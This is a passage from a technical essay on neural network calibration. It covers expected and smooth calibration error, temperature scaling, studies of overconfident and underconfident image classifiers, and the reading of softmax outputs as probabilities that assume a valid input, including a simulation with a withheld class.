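| 0.33 to 0.60 | 20 | 0.50 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 30 | 0.70 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 to 1.00 | 50 | 0.92 | 41 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.09, the sum of the last column. With a single bin for all 100 predictions, the average confidence would be 0.77 and the accuracy 0.70, so the ECE would be 0.07. The network is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the others, and merging the bins lets these errors partly cancel.

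The same cancellation can occur inside any bin. Suppose a bin contains 100 predictions with confidence 0.65, of which 75 are correct, and 100 with confidence 0.75, of which 65 are correct. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so the gap is zero, although each group's confidence differs from its accuracy by 0.10. Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that, with fixed bins and unlimited data, binning can underestimate the true error but never overestimate it.

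Narrower bins reduce this problem but leave fewer predictions in each, so chance alone can produce gaps between accuracy and confidence. If a bin holds ten predictions with confidence 0.80 from a perfectly calibrated network, the average gap is about 0.10. With 1,000 predictions it is about 0.01. Since ECE ignores the sign of each gap, these chance gaps inflate ECE instead of canceling out. Corrections for this bias exist, and *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) applies one in its experiments.

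The bias also differs between networks, so a lower ECE does not by itself show better calibration. Vaicenavicius and colleagues suggest estimating how large an ECE a perfectly calibrated network would get by chance. They resample the network's outputs, draw artificial labels using those outputs as the true probabilities, and recompute the ECE many times. If the real ECE is larger than nearly all of the simulated ones, chance is a poor explanation for it. A network with a smaller ECE can fail this test while one with a larger ECE passes.

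Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, show how strongly the measured error can depend on the bins. Their example has two equally common inputs, one always labelled "no" and the other always "yes". A forecaster who gives "yes" a probability of 0.50 for both is perfectly calibrated. If the forecasts change to 0.49 for the "no" input and 0.51 for the "yes" input, the calibration error without bins jumps from 0 to 0.49, because the label is always "yes" when the forecast is 0.51 and never "yes" when it is 0.49. With an odd number of equal-width bins (and not too many), both forecasts fall into the middle bin and the ECE is 0. With an even number, a boundary at 0.50 separates them and the ECE is 0.49. Błasiok and colleagues also cite two studies of real networks in which the number of bins changed which of two networks looked better calibrated.

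ECE in its usual form also covers only the top prediction, so the classifier that gave horses a probability of zero would have an ECE of zero. One remedy is to compute a similar error for each class and average them, but this would still miss the problem in the six-row example. Binning all the class probabilities together would catch it, but with many classes most of the bins would be empty. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) note in *h-calibration* that for one family of estimators the data needed grows exponentially with the number of classes, and ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, has 1,000.

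ECE is still widely used despite these problems. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, suggests it may be "easy, intuitive and just good enough for most applications". That seems reasonable for detecting a large calibration error across thousands of predictions, but not for ranking two networks whose ECEs differ by a fraction of a percentage point.

### Smooth calibration error

Smooth calibration error avoids bins. Its standard form is for yes-or-no forecasts, such as "dog" or "not dog". Let v be the output for "yes", and let t be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Imagine an auditor who multiplies each error, t − v, by a weight η(v) between −1 and 1, and then averages the results. The smooth calibration error is the largest average that the auditor can achieve:

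smCE = max over η of the average of (t − v) η(v)

The weight may depend only on the output, and it must be 1-Lipschitz, which means that two outputs that differ by 0.02, for example, must have weights that differ by at most 0.02. Without the Lipschitz restriction, the auditor would choose +1 wherever the outputs are too low and −1 wherever they are too high. Gopalan and Hu show that the result would be the ECE without bins.

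For the forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51, the smooth calibration error is 0.0049. The ECE of 0.49 is correct, since forecasts of 0.51 come true every time. But moving each forecast by 0.01, to 0.5, would make them perfectly calibrated, and the smooth error is small because that change is small. In general, a small smooth error means that some perfectly calibrated forecaster makes forecasts close to the ones under test.

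The difference between the smooth calibration error and ECE matters less when the true frequency changes gradually with the output. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) gives bounds showing that, in this case, a small smooth error implies a small ECE. The smooth error can be estimated efficiently from samples, but Gopalan and Hu say that it does not extend well to many classes, and that no known measure has all the properties they want.

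### When a low loss implies calibration

Training rarely reaches the minimum of the loss, where the outputs equal the class probabilities. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that calibration requires much less. The outputs are calibrated when adjusting them afterwards, without looking at the inputs again, could not reduce the loss.

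Suppose "dog" is true for 80% of the photographs with a dog output of 0.90. Changing those outputs to 0.80 would reduce any strictly proper loss. If no such change would reduce the loss at any output value, the outputs already match the frequencies. Conversely, if the outputs match the frequencies, no such change can reduce a proper loss.

The main theorem extends this to outputs that are only nearly calibrated. It allows adjustments from v to v + η(v), where η is again 1-Lipschitz and the result stays between 0 and 1. Let the post-processing gap be the largest reduction in average squared error that such an adjustment can achieve. Then

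smCE² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smCE

The proof takes only a few lines. Expanding (t − v − η)² shows that an adjustment reduces the loss by

2 × average of (t − v)η − average of η²

The upper bound holds because the first average is at most the smooth calibration error and the second can't be negative. For the lower bound, let η be the auditor's best weights, so that the average of (t − v)η equals the smooth calibration error β. Adjusting the outputs by βη reduces the squared error by at least 2β² − β² = β², because η² is never above 1. Limiting the adjusted outputs to the range from 0 to 1 never increases the squared error. So if no allowed adjustment can reduce the squared error by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01.

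For cross-entropy, the adjustments have to apply to the log-odds, ln(v/(1 − v)), rather than to v. Otherwise a few forecasts extremely close to 0 or 1 could allow an enormous reduction in loss even when the smooth error is small. With this change, Błasiok and colleagues prove a similar pair of bounds.

Calibration can fail even when training finds the lowest loss available to a model. In one example, "no" inputs are spread evenly between −3 and 1 and "yes" inputs between −1 and 3, with equal numbers of each. The true probability of "yes" is 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can only fit an S-shaped curve, which rises gradually through the middle section, so its outputs there do not match the frequencies. Outputting 0.5 everywhere would be perfectly calibrated, but the curve has a lower loss.

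A deep network is more flexible, since a few extra layers could make the kind of adjustment that the theorem allows. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that if such an easy improvement existed, further training or a slightly deeper network would usually have found it. They prove a version of this for an idealised procedure that minimises the loss plus a penalty for complexity, provided that the adjustment adds little to the penalty. They describe the argument as heuristic for networks trained in the ordinary way.

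The theorem is also about the expected loss on new inputs, not the training loss. Błasiok and colleagues suggest this difference is one reason why some earlier image classifiers, trained on small datasets, were poorly calibrated and later ones, trained on far more data, were not. The theorem covers yes-or-no labels, so it can apply to the dog output alone, or to whether the top prediction is right, but not to the whole output. It also doesn't guarantee refinement, since the program that always outputs the class frequencies has a post-processing gap of zero.

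### The population of inputs

Whether a network is calibrated can depend on the collection of inputs used to measure it. Suppose a network has a confidence of 0.80 on each of 900 daytime photographs and 100 night photographs, and it is right on 738 of the daytime ones and 62 of the night ones. It is right on 800 of the 1,000 overall, so its confidence matches its accuracy on the whole collection. On a wildlife camera that works only at night, predictions with the same confidence would be right 62% of the time. The network from the earlier example that moves to a stable full of horses has a similar problem, caused by a change in how common each class is.

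Gopalan and Hu give the example of a disease predictor that is calibrated for patients in general but not for a small group with a particular medical history. Multicalibration is stricter and requires calibration within every group on a chosen list. If the list included a separate group for every distinct input, the outputs would have to equal the class probabilities. In practice there is too little data for that, so someone has to decide which groups matter. They also have to decide whether the population includes objects outside the network's classes, such as teapots, because a network calibrated on photographs of cats, dogs and horses can be badly overconfident once other objects are included.

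## How well calibrated networks are on familiar classes

Researchers have measured the calibration of neural networks for more than twenty years, mostly on test sets in which every input belongs to a trained class. On such a test set, P(k|x) equals P(k|x,s), so any calibration error comes from the network itself. Some networks have been nearly calibrated, many have been overconfident, and more recently quite a few have been underconfident.

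### From small networks to deep ones

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, compared ten learning algorithms on eight yes-or-no problems, such as telling the letter O from the other 25 letters. They trained each model on 4,000 examples and sorted its predictions on new examples into ten bins. They then plotted the share of positive cases in each bin against the average output, so that a calibrated model's points would lie on the diagonal. Boosted decision trees produced too few outputs near 0 and 1, and naive Bayes classifiers produced too many. The neural networks followed the diagonal closely, and correcting their outputs seemed to help slightly on only one of the eight problems.

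These plots show that a small network could be well calibrated, but not that a typical one was. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana trained many versions of each algorithm and plotted the best-calibrated version for each problem, which makes the networks look somewhat better.

Twelve years later, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) reported "with great surprise" in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that this was no longer true. They compared a five-layer LeNet (designed in 1998) with a 110-layer ResNet (designed in 2016) on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was far higher than its accuracy. The table gives some of their measurements of expected calibration error (ECE) before and after a correction called temperature scaling.

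| Test data | Network | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet, 5 layers | 3.02% | 0.93% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| House numbers | ResNet, 152 layers | 0.44% | 0.17% |
| Reuters news articles | Averaging network, 3 layers | 0.85% | 0.91% |

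The low ECE for house numbers is less impressive given that the network's error rate was only 1.98%. Confidence can't exceed 1, so a network's average confidence can exceed its accuracy by no more than its error rate. Guo and colleagues note that the ratio of ECE to error was about the same on this dataset as on the others.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling leaves the trained network alone and divides all of its logits by a single positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

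y_k = exp(a_k / T) / Σ exp(a_i / T)

To choose T, we run the network on labelled examples that it did not train on and record the logits. We then find the T that gives the lowest average cross-entropy on those examples, and use it for every later input. Guo and colleagues found that the search takes a fraction of a second.

Suppose the animal classifier gives a photograph logits of 4 for dog, 2 for cat and 0 for horse. The softmax outputs are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. With T = 2, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the outputs become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

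Suppose a network gives each of 1,000 held-out photographs logits of 4, 2 and 0 for its first, second and third choices. The first choice is right for 665 of them, the second for 245 and the third for 90. The average cross-entropy is 0.99 at T = 1, 0.83 at T = 2 and 0.86 at T = 3. The minimum is at T = 2, where the outputs match the observed shares.

A temperature below 1 raises the top output. With T = 0.5, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 4, 2 and 0, and the dog output rises from 0.665 to 0.867. As T approaches zero, the top output approaches 1, and as T grows, every output approaches 1/K.

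Dividing the logits by a positive number does not change their order. If dog has the largest logit before the division, it still has the largest afterwards, so the predicted class for every input stays the same, and so does the accuracy.

A single temperature T can only correct an error that the inputs share. If a network is overconfident on indoor photographs and equally underconfident on outdoor ones, the best T will be near 1 and both errors will remain. In the networks of 2017, the error was mostly shared. Guo and colleagues also tried a separate multiplier for each class, and the fitted multipliers were nearly equal. A more flexible method, which mixes the logits through a full matrix, raised the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 25.49%. It had to fit about 10,000 parameters on only 5,000 held-out images.

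*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) calls temperature scaling the most widely deployed correction of its kind. The paper also points out that fitting T to one label per example treats that label as certain, so the method has the limitation already described for images on which annotators disagree.

### The image classifiers of 2021

Guo and colleagues' results suggested that networks would become less calibrated as they became larger and more accurate. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues tested this on 180 image classifiers, using ImageNet and altered versions of it (*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 2021). The newer designs included MLP-Mixer and the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Neither uses the convolutions (small sliding filters) of earlier image networks.

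Both designs were more accurate and better calibrated than the 2017 networks. Most of the models were still slightly overconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the only model family trained with label smoothing, was strongly underconfident.

Minderer and colleagues trained one network design with several amounts of label smoothing. More smoothing gave lower confidence. The smoothed networks had the lowest ECE before temperature scaling, but the network trained without smoothing was the best calibrated after it. They concluded that label smoothing lowers confidence much as temperature scaling does, but without fitting the amount to the data.

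They also tested the networks on ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photographs damaged by blur, pixelation and other effects at five levels of severity. These are out-of-distribution inputs, but their classes are familiar. As the damage increased, accuracy fell and overconfidence usually grew. Calibration declined more slowly in Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers than in the other families, and more slowly in large networks than in small ones. An underconfident network could even appear better calibrated, because damage lowers accuracy more than confidence and so narrows the gap between them.

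The ECE values in these two studies are not directly comparable, because Guo and colleagues used 15 bins and Minderer and colleagues used 100. Minderer and colleagues' ranking of the families mostly stayed the same with other numbers of bins, and with squared error or cross-entropy in place of ECE.

### Underconfidence since 2025

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six pretrained networks on ImageNet. The three newer ones, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were all underconfident. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the photographs correctly and had an ECE of 9.4%, while an older Vision Transformer classified 81.8% correctly and had an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling, which adjusts confidence with a single number, removed most of ConvNeXt's calibration error, reducing the two ECEs to 1.6% and 2.1% respectively.

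Networks make more mistakes on ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the original, but the newer networks' calibration improved on it. Their ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points, while the older networks' ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points. Much of the improvement is probably due to the offsetting effect that Minderer and colleagues had described. If a network has a confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.90, a shift that lowers its accuracy to 0.80 without changing its confidence makes it look perfectly calibrated.

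By the same arithmetic, temperature scaling can make calibration worse. Fitting T on the original photographs raises this network's confidence to 0.90, which is too high for the shifted ones. On the two most damaged levels of ImageNet-C, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 points. Even so, the newer networks seem more robust. Their confidence rose less relative to their accuracy as the damage increased, and after correction their ECE stayed below that of the older networks even under severe shifts.

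A study from the following month appears to show a different effect of pretraining. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks, including mammograms, chest X-rays and wildlife photographs. Some started from foundation models, which are networks pretrained on very large general collections, and others from random weights. The classifiers built on foundation models were consistently better calibrated, both on ordinary test data and on data from other scanners, hospitals or places.

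The two studies may conflict because they made different comparisons. Hekler and colleagues downloaded trained networks, each with its own training recipe, whereas Roschewitz and colleagues applied the same set of losses to all of theirs. Pretraining on a large collection therefore probably doesn't cause underconfidence by itself. The Vision Transformer that Hekler and colleagues tested was also pretrained on a large collection, and its error was much smaller than ConvNeXt's.

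Roschewitz and colleagues also found that improving calibration under shift often made it worse on ordinary test data. When outputs were not corrected after training, combining label smoothing with a loss term that rewards spread-out outputs gave the best calibration under shift. Both techniques lower the network's confidence, so we would expect this result if most networks become overconfident when their inputs change.

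Several medical studies also report underconfidence. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), a Vision Transformer and a 50-layer ResNet classified brain scans for tumours. The fitted temperature averaged 0.62 and reduced the ECE from 6.6% to 2.0% for the transformer and from 7.2% to 1.6% for the ResNet. *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026) reports even lower temperatures for classifiers of cervical cells, an average of 0.40 for a DenseNet and about 0.25 for two transformers. The search allowed no value below 0.25, so the best temperature for the transformers may have been lower still. However, each fit used only a small set of examples.

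The chest X-ray networks in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) had fitted temperatures between 0.75 and 0.82. They score each disease with a separate logistic function rather than a softmax, but dividing the logits by T works the same way. On X-rays from a different collection, these temperatures improved the ECE in some cases and worsened it in others. They also consistently raised the networks' confidence in wrong answers, because a temperature below 1 pushes every output towards 0 or 1. An average such as ECE can hide this increased confidence in wrong answers.

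Overconfidence has not disappeared, however. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) reports severe overconfidence on test images in networks trained with Muon, a recent alternative to the usual training procedures. Calibration error can also still be very large. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues trained a 50-layer ResNet with ordinary cross-entropy and measured an ECE of 5.95% on CIFAR-100. On a version of the dataset in which some classes have far fewer training images than others, the ECE was 21.70%. Label smoothing raised the ECE on the original dataset to 11.02% and lowered it on the imbalanced version to 9.21%. These results are consistent with smoothing making the first network underconfident and offsetting overconfidence in the second, though ECE doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error.

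So the direction of the error has changed for some networks, but not all. The architecture doesn't determine the direction, since ResNets and DenseNets were overconfident in the 2017 study and underconfident in the medical studies of 2026.

### Why networks become overconfident

The best-supported explanation is that training keeps enlarging the weights after the model classifies every training example correctly, a process that Wu and colleagues analysed in logistic regression. Deep networks are usually trained past that point too, and larger logits still lower their training loss. For the dog photograph with logits of 2, 1 and 0, doubling the logits cuts the loss from 0.41 to 0.14 without changing the prediction.

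Suppose that on new photographs the network's first choice is right for 70% of them and its second choice is right for the rest, with the same logits as before. Doubling the logits then raises the average loss from 0.71 to 0.74, because the extra loss on the mistakes outweighs the reduction on the correct predictions. Accuracy stays at 70%, but confidence rises from 0.665 to 0.867.

Guo and colleagues found that, late in training, the cross-entropy of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 test images began to rise while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. Anyone using accuracy to decide when to stop would therefore have kept training and ended up with worse probabilities. Minderer and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they varied the length of pretraining but kept the amount of data fixed. For one large network, longer pretraining cut the error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised the ECE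 from 1.9% to 2.8%.

The networks trained with Muon in *Too Sharp, Too Sure* are a more extreme case. They had unusually large margins on the training examples, meaning that the logit of the true class was far above the others. Their ECE there was close to zero because they were almost always right and almost certain, but they were badly overconfident on test images.

Network size matters less for calibration than it seemed to in 2017. Guo and colleagues varied the depth and width of a ResNet separately, and its ECE grew substantially with each. They suggested that a larger network can reach a lower training loss and so becomes more confident. Minderer and colleagues also found higher ECE in the larger members of most families, but the increase was often small. In one pair of Vision Transformers, the larger had an ECE of 1.7% and an error rate of 11.8%, compared with 1.0% and 19.4% for the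 smaller. Size also doesn't explain the differences between families. The Vision Transformers were better calibrated than AlexNet, a network from 2012, even though the largest of them has ten times as many weights.

Guo and colleagues also examined the declining use of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In a 110-layer ResNet, increasing weight decay kept reducing the ECE well after it had stopped improving accuracy, which fits the explanation based on growing logits. They also tested batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. It made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but less well calibrated, and they found it hard to determine why.

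They declined to claim that these factors cause miscalibration. That seems a little too cautious for the networks they tested, since they changed one setting at a time. But we can't tell from the experiments how much each factor contributed to the difference between the networks of 2005 and those of 2017. Remedies based on these ideas have had mixed success. Huang and colleagues cite a dozen papers that report poor results from regularisation, averaging several networks or penalising confident outputs.

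A shortage of training data is another plausible cause of miscalibration, which Błasiok and colleagues suggested when discussing their theorem. In the closest test, Minderer and colleagues pretrained the same network on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, then trained all three versions on the same 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. After temperature scaling, the ECE was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%, respectively. Because only the pretraining data varied, the result doesn't show the effect of having more data in the final training stage.

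The causes of underconfidence in newer networks are less clear. Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining, data augmentation and regularisation as possible causes, but did not separate their effects. When they fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT on skin images, the ECE of both networks rose as the images were more heavily damaged, as it does in older networks. They took this as a sign that training matters more than architecture.

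Label smoothing could produce an error close to ConvNeXt's measured ECE of 9.4%. With 1,000 classes and ε = 0.1, a network that minimized the smoothed loss would have an average confidence of about nine tenths of its accuracy. At ConvNeXt's accuracy of 86.2%, the gap would be 8.6 percentage points. The match may be a coincidence, and only retraining the network without smoothing would show whether smoothing causes the error.

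### Whether softmax is overconfident in general

ConvNeXt, BEiT, EVA and several of the medical networks are underconfident, but researchers still often describe neural networks as overconfident without qualification. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, writes that they are more overconfident than their predecessors, and Tao and colleagues credit Guo and colleagues with establishing that accurate modern networks are "systematically overconfident". That description was fair for most of the networks that Guo and colleagues tested, but it is false as a general statement about softmax classifiers.

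The softmax formula does not inherently produce overconfidence or underconfidence. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes an extreme case of underconfidence in CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a caption. Its raw scores are cosine similarities, which lie between −1 and 1. If we apply a softmax directly to these scores for 1,000 classes, the top output can't exceed 0.0074, even for a perfect match. Dividing the scores by a small temperature removes most of this underconfidence, and Minderer and colleagues found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy.

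Two narrower statements have better support. Large image networks trained with plain cross-entropy until they fit nearly all of their training examples are usually overconfident on new ones. When photographs of familiar classes are harder than those in training, confidence usually falls by less than accuracy, whether the network was previously overconfident or underconfident. The quickest check for a particular network is to fit the temperature T on labelled examples from the setting where people will use it. A value clearly above 1 indicates overconfidence in that setting, and a value clearly below 1 indicates underconfidence.

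## What changes when the probability assumes a valid input

In use, a classifier may receive inputs outside the classes in its test set, such as teapots. The probability that an input x shows a dog is then lower than the probability that it shows a dog given that it is valid. The first probability divided by the second is the probability that the input is valid, P(s|x).

### The product formula

Take any trained class k, such as dog. An input that shows a dog is either valid or invalid, so

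P(k|x) = P(k, s|x) + P(k, not s|x)

where the comma means that both things hold. Dog is a trained class, so an invalid dog is a contradiction and its probability is zero. By the definition of conditional probability, the term that remains is P(k|x,s) times P(s|x). Therefore

P(k|x) = P(k|x,s) × P(s|x)

This multiplication gave the 0.18 for the blurred brown shape. Summing the formula over all the trained classes gives P(s|x), because the values of P(k|x,s) sum to one.

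Every trained class has the same factor P(s|x), so the factor cancels when we divide one class's probability by another's. A dog is 18 times as likely as a cat for the blurred shape, whether or not we assume the input is valid. The difference between two logits therefore has the same meaning under both readings. If the outputs are accurate, the dog logit is ln 18, or 2.89, above the cat logit. The order of the trained classes is also the same, so a program that only has to choose among them needs no correction.

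A program that can also answer "none of these" needs an estimate of P(s|x), the probability that the input is valid. If the network's confidence c matches P(k|x,s), "none of these" is the most probable answer when 1 − P(s|x) is greater than c × P(s|x), or equivalently when P(s|x) is below 1/(1 + c). This threshold is 0.53 at a confidence of 0.90 and 0.71 at a confidence of 0.40, so at the lower confidence a 29% chance of an invalid input is enough to make "none of these" the most probable answer.

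The correction can also reverse the order of two inputs. Suppose a cat flap has a camera and a classifier trained on cats and dogs. At night the classifier gives one visitor a cat output of 0.95, but half of the visitors that look like this are raccoons, so the probability of a cat is 0.475. In daylight it gives another visitor a cat output of 0.70, and no raccoons come in the daytime, so the probability stays 0.70. If the flap opened only for outputs above 0.90, it would admit the first visitor and shut out the second, even though the second is more likely to be a cat.

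Neither factor in the formula determines the other. A photograph that certainly shows a cat or a dog, but is too dark to tell which, has a validity probability of 1 and class probabilities near 0.5. A photograph of a teapot can have a dog output of 0.90 even though its validity probability is near 0. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes this objection to methods that look for foreign inputs by checking whether the classifier is uncertain. Such methods measure uncertainty about which trained label to assign, not about where the input came from.

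### Luce's choice axiom

The product formula has the same form as a rule that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in the 1950s for how people choose. Let A be a menu and B a shorter menu taken from it. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, write the rule for an item a on the shorter menu as

p(a, A) = p(a, B) × p(B, A)

Here p(a, A) is the probability of choosing a from the full menu A, p(a, B) is the probability of choosing it from the shorter menu B, and p(B, A) is the probability that a choice from A is also in B. If A is everything a picture could show and B is the list of trained classes, these three terms correspond to P(k|x), P(k|x,s) and P(s|x).

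The axiom is equivalent to saying that the odds between two items do not depend on what else is on the menu. Luce also proved that, if every item has some chance of being chosen over any other, the axiom holds exactly when each item has a fixed score α and

p(a, A) = exp(α(a)) / Σ exp(α(b))

with the sum running over the menu. This is the softmax formula, with the scores as logits. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues extend the theorem to choosers who never pick some items. In that case a preference first removes the inferior items, and the softmax formula divides the probability among the rest.

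The axiom is an empirical claim about people's choices, and it can be false. Suppose 30% of a restaurant's customers order fish, 20% order beef and 50% order lentils. If the lentils run out, the axiom predicts that 60% will order fish and 40% beef. But if the customers who wanted lentils avoid meat and all switch to fish, 80% will order fish and 20% beef.

For class probabilities the rule can't fail in this way. Assuming that a photograph shows a cat, a dog or a horse removes the other possibilities without giving anyone a new choice to make. Luce observed that the axiom has the form of conditional probability. But if we retrain an actual network with teapots as a fourth class, its weights change, and the ratio of its dog score to its cat score may change too. The ratio is sure to stay the same only if both versions output the true class probabilities.

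A classifier trained only on dogs, cats and horses has no score for "none of these". Luce's formula gives the size that score would need to be. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 for dog, cat and horse, the exponentials sum to 11.11. If the probability that the input is valid were 0.20, "none of these" would need an exponential four times that sum, or 44.4, which corresponds to a logit of 3.79. Including it would change the outputs from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.133, 0.049 and 0.018, with 0.80 for "none of these". Training fits the three scores to each other but gives the network no examples from which to learn the fourth.

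### Who stated the condition

Bridle's 1989 word recogniser has one statistical model per word. Model k gives the likelihood L_k, the probability that word k would produce the recorded sound. The output for word k is L_k divided by the sum of all the likelihoods. For the outputs to be word probabilities, Bridle required the sound to come from one of the known models and the models to be equally likely beforehand. A cough would break the first requirement, which he left out of the more general parts of the paper.

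Most of a typical picture is background, so designers of object detectors had a practical reason to separate the probability that an object is present from the probability of its class. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced YOLO, a detector that divides a picture into a 7 by 7 grid. For each cell, the network outputs 20 class scores, written as Pr(Class|Object), and two boxes, each with a score that combines how likely it is to contain an object with how well it fits. When the detector is in use, it multiplies the class scores by each box's score, which gives Pr(Class) times a measure of fit.

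YOLO's class scores are conditional on a cell containing an object because Redmon and colleagues trained them with a loss that penalises wrong class scores only in such cells. Background therefore doesn't directly affect the values the scores are trained towards. Leaving invalid inputs out of an ordinary classifier's training data has the same effect on its outputs. YOLO uses squared error for its class scores rather than a softmax with cross-entropy, but both losses are minimised when the scores match the class frequencies among the examples included in the loss.

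YOLO's training data has labels for only 20 classes, so a cell that contains just a teapot counts as empty. "Object" therefore means roughly "valid input". But the box score is not an exact probability of validity, because Redmon and colleagues halved the weight of errors on boxes without an object to compensate for how common empty cells are. If the boxes always fitted perfectly and the true probability of an object were 0.20, the score that minimized the expected training loss would be 0.20/(0.20 + 0.5 × 0.80), or about 0.33.

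The condition is especially easy to see in *YOLO9000* (2016), a later version of the detector that uses softmaxes. It arranges thousands of categories in a tree, from "physical object" at the root down to breeds such as Norfolk terrier. At each branch, a separate softmax divides the probability among the subcategories, assuming that the picture belongs to the category above. To get the probability of a Norfolk terrier, the program multiplies the outputs along the path to the root. If the softmax for terriers gives "Norfolk terrier" 0.60, and the outputs along the rest of the path multiply to 0.90, the result is 0.54.

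The result is 0.54 times the probability that there is a physical object. *YOLO9000* sets that probability to 1 for ordinary classification and uses the box score for detection. If the box score is 0.30, the result falls to 0.16, even though the softmax outputs are the same. A conditional output can also be harmless when the input breaks its condition. Given a photograph of a cat, the softmax for terriers still divides 100% among the breeds, but the product stays small if the network gives "terrier" a low probability higher in the tree.

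In work on Thai finger spelling first presented at a workshop in September 2018, Nakjai and Katanyukul defined the output of an ordinary softmax classifier as P(k|x,s), the probability of class k given the image x and the condition s that the image shows a valid sign. By Bayes' rule, this equals P(k,s|x) divided by the sum of P(k,s|x) over all classes. They noticed that this expression resembles the softmax formula, so they proposed estimating P(s|x), the probability that the image shows a valid sign, from the logits.

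Three months later, Yoshihashi, You and colleagues also wrote the softmax output as a probability that assumes a known class, in *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2018). In open-set recognition, a classifier must recognise the classes it was trained on and flag anything else. Katanyukul and Nakjai later credited both this paper and YOLO with the condition that the input is valid. The condition follows from training only on valid inputs, and several people had needed it for their own problems. Nakjai and Katanyukul's contribution was to treat it as a correction to the usual reading of softmax outputs. With a third author, they also ran a simulation that compares the two readings directly.

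### A simulation with known probabilities

For real photographs, nobody knows the true P(k|x) or P(k|x,s). Nakjai and colleagues therefore generated artificial data, as Richard and Lippmann had done in 1991, but added a class that they withheld from training. Each input was a point in a plane. All four classes were round Gaussian clouds with a standard deviation of 3 in each direction. The trained classes 0, 1 and 2 were centred at (0, 0), (9, 6) and (0, 12), and the withheld class was centred between them at (4.5, 6).

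They built five versions of the problem. The trained classes were equally common in every version, but the withheld class's share of all inputs ranged from 10% to 94%. For each version they trained a new network with 16 hidden units and a three-class softmax on about 1,500 points from the trained classes. They then ran it on about 500 new points from the same classes and calculated the mean squared difference between its outputs and each of the two probabilities.

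| Share of withheld class | Error against probability given the input | Error against probability given a valid input | Validity probability at (4.5, 6) | Probability of class 1 at (4.5, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0044 | 0.0017 | 0.553 | 0.435 |
| 0.40 | 0.0299 | 0.0009 | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| 0.70 | 0.0748 | 0.0017 | 0.056 | 0.044 |
| 0.91 | 0.1424 | 0.0010 | 0.013 | 0.011 |
| 0.94 | 0.1876 | 0.0008 | 0.009 | 0.007 |

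The error values come from Nakjai and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated from the formulas for the clouds. Nakjai and colleagues rounded every coordinate down to a whole number, so the exact probabilities for their data differ slightly from the calculated ones.

In the version calculated here, the withheld class has a share of 0.70 and each trained class has 0.10. A cloud's density at distance r from its centre is proportional to exp(−r²/18). The point (4.5, 6) is at the centre of the withheld class, 4.5 from the centre of class 1, and 7.5 from the centres of classes 0 and 2.

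| Class | Relative density | Share of inputs | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.044 | 0.10 | 0.0044 |
| 1 | 0.325 | 0.10 | 0.0325 |
| 2 | 0.044 | 0.10 | 0.0044 |
| Withheld | 1.000 | 0.70 | 0.7000 |

The products for the trained classes sum to 0.0413, and all four sum to 0.7413. Bayes' rule then gives

P(1|x,s) = 0.0325 / 0.0413 = 0.79

P(s|x) = 0.0413 / 0.7413 = 0.056

P(1|x) = 0.0325 / 0.7413 = 0.044

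and 0.79 × 0.056 is 0.044, as the product formula requires. A perfectly trained network would output 0.79 for class 1 at a point where more than nine inputs in ten belong to none of its classes. Nakjai and colleagues plotted the actual outputs at this point and two others, and they were much closer to P(k|x,s) than to P(k|x).

### How much the simulation shows

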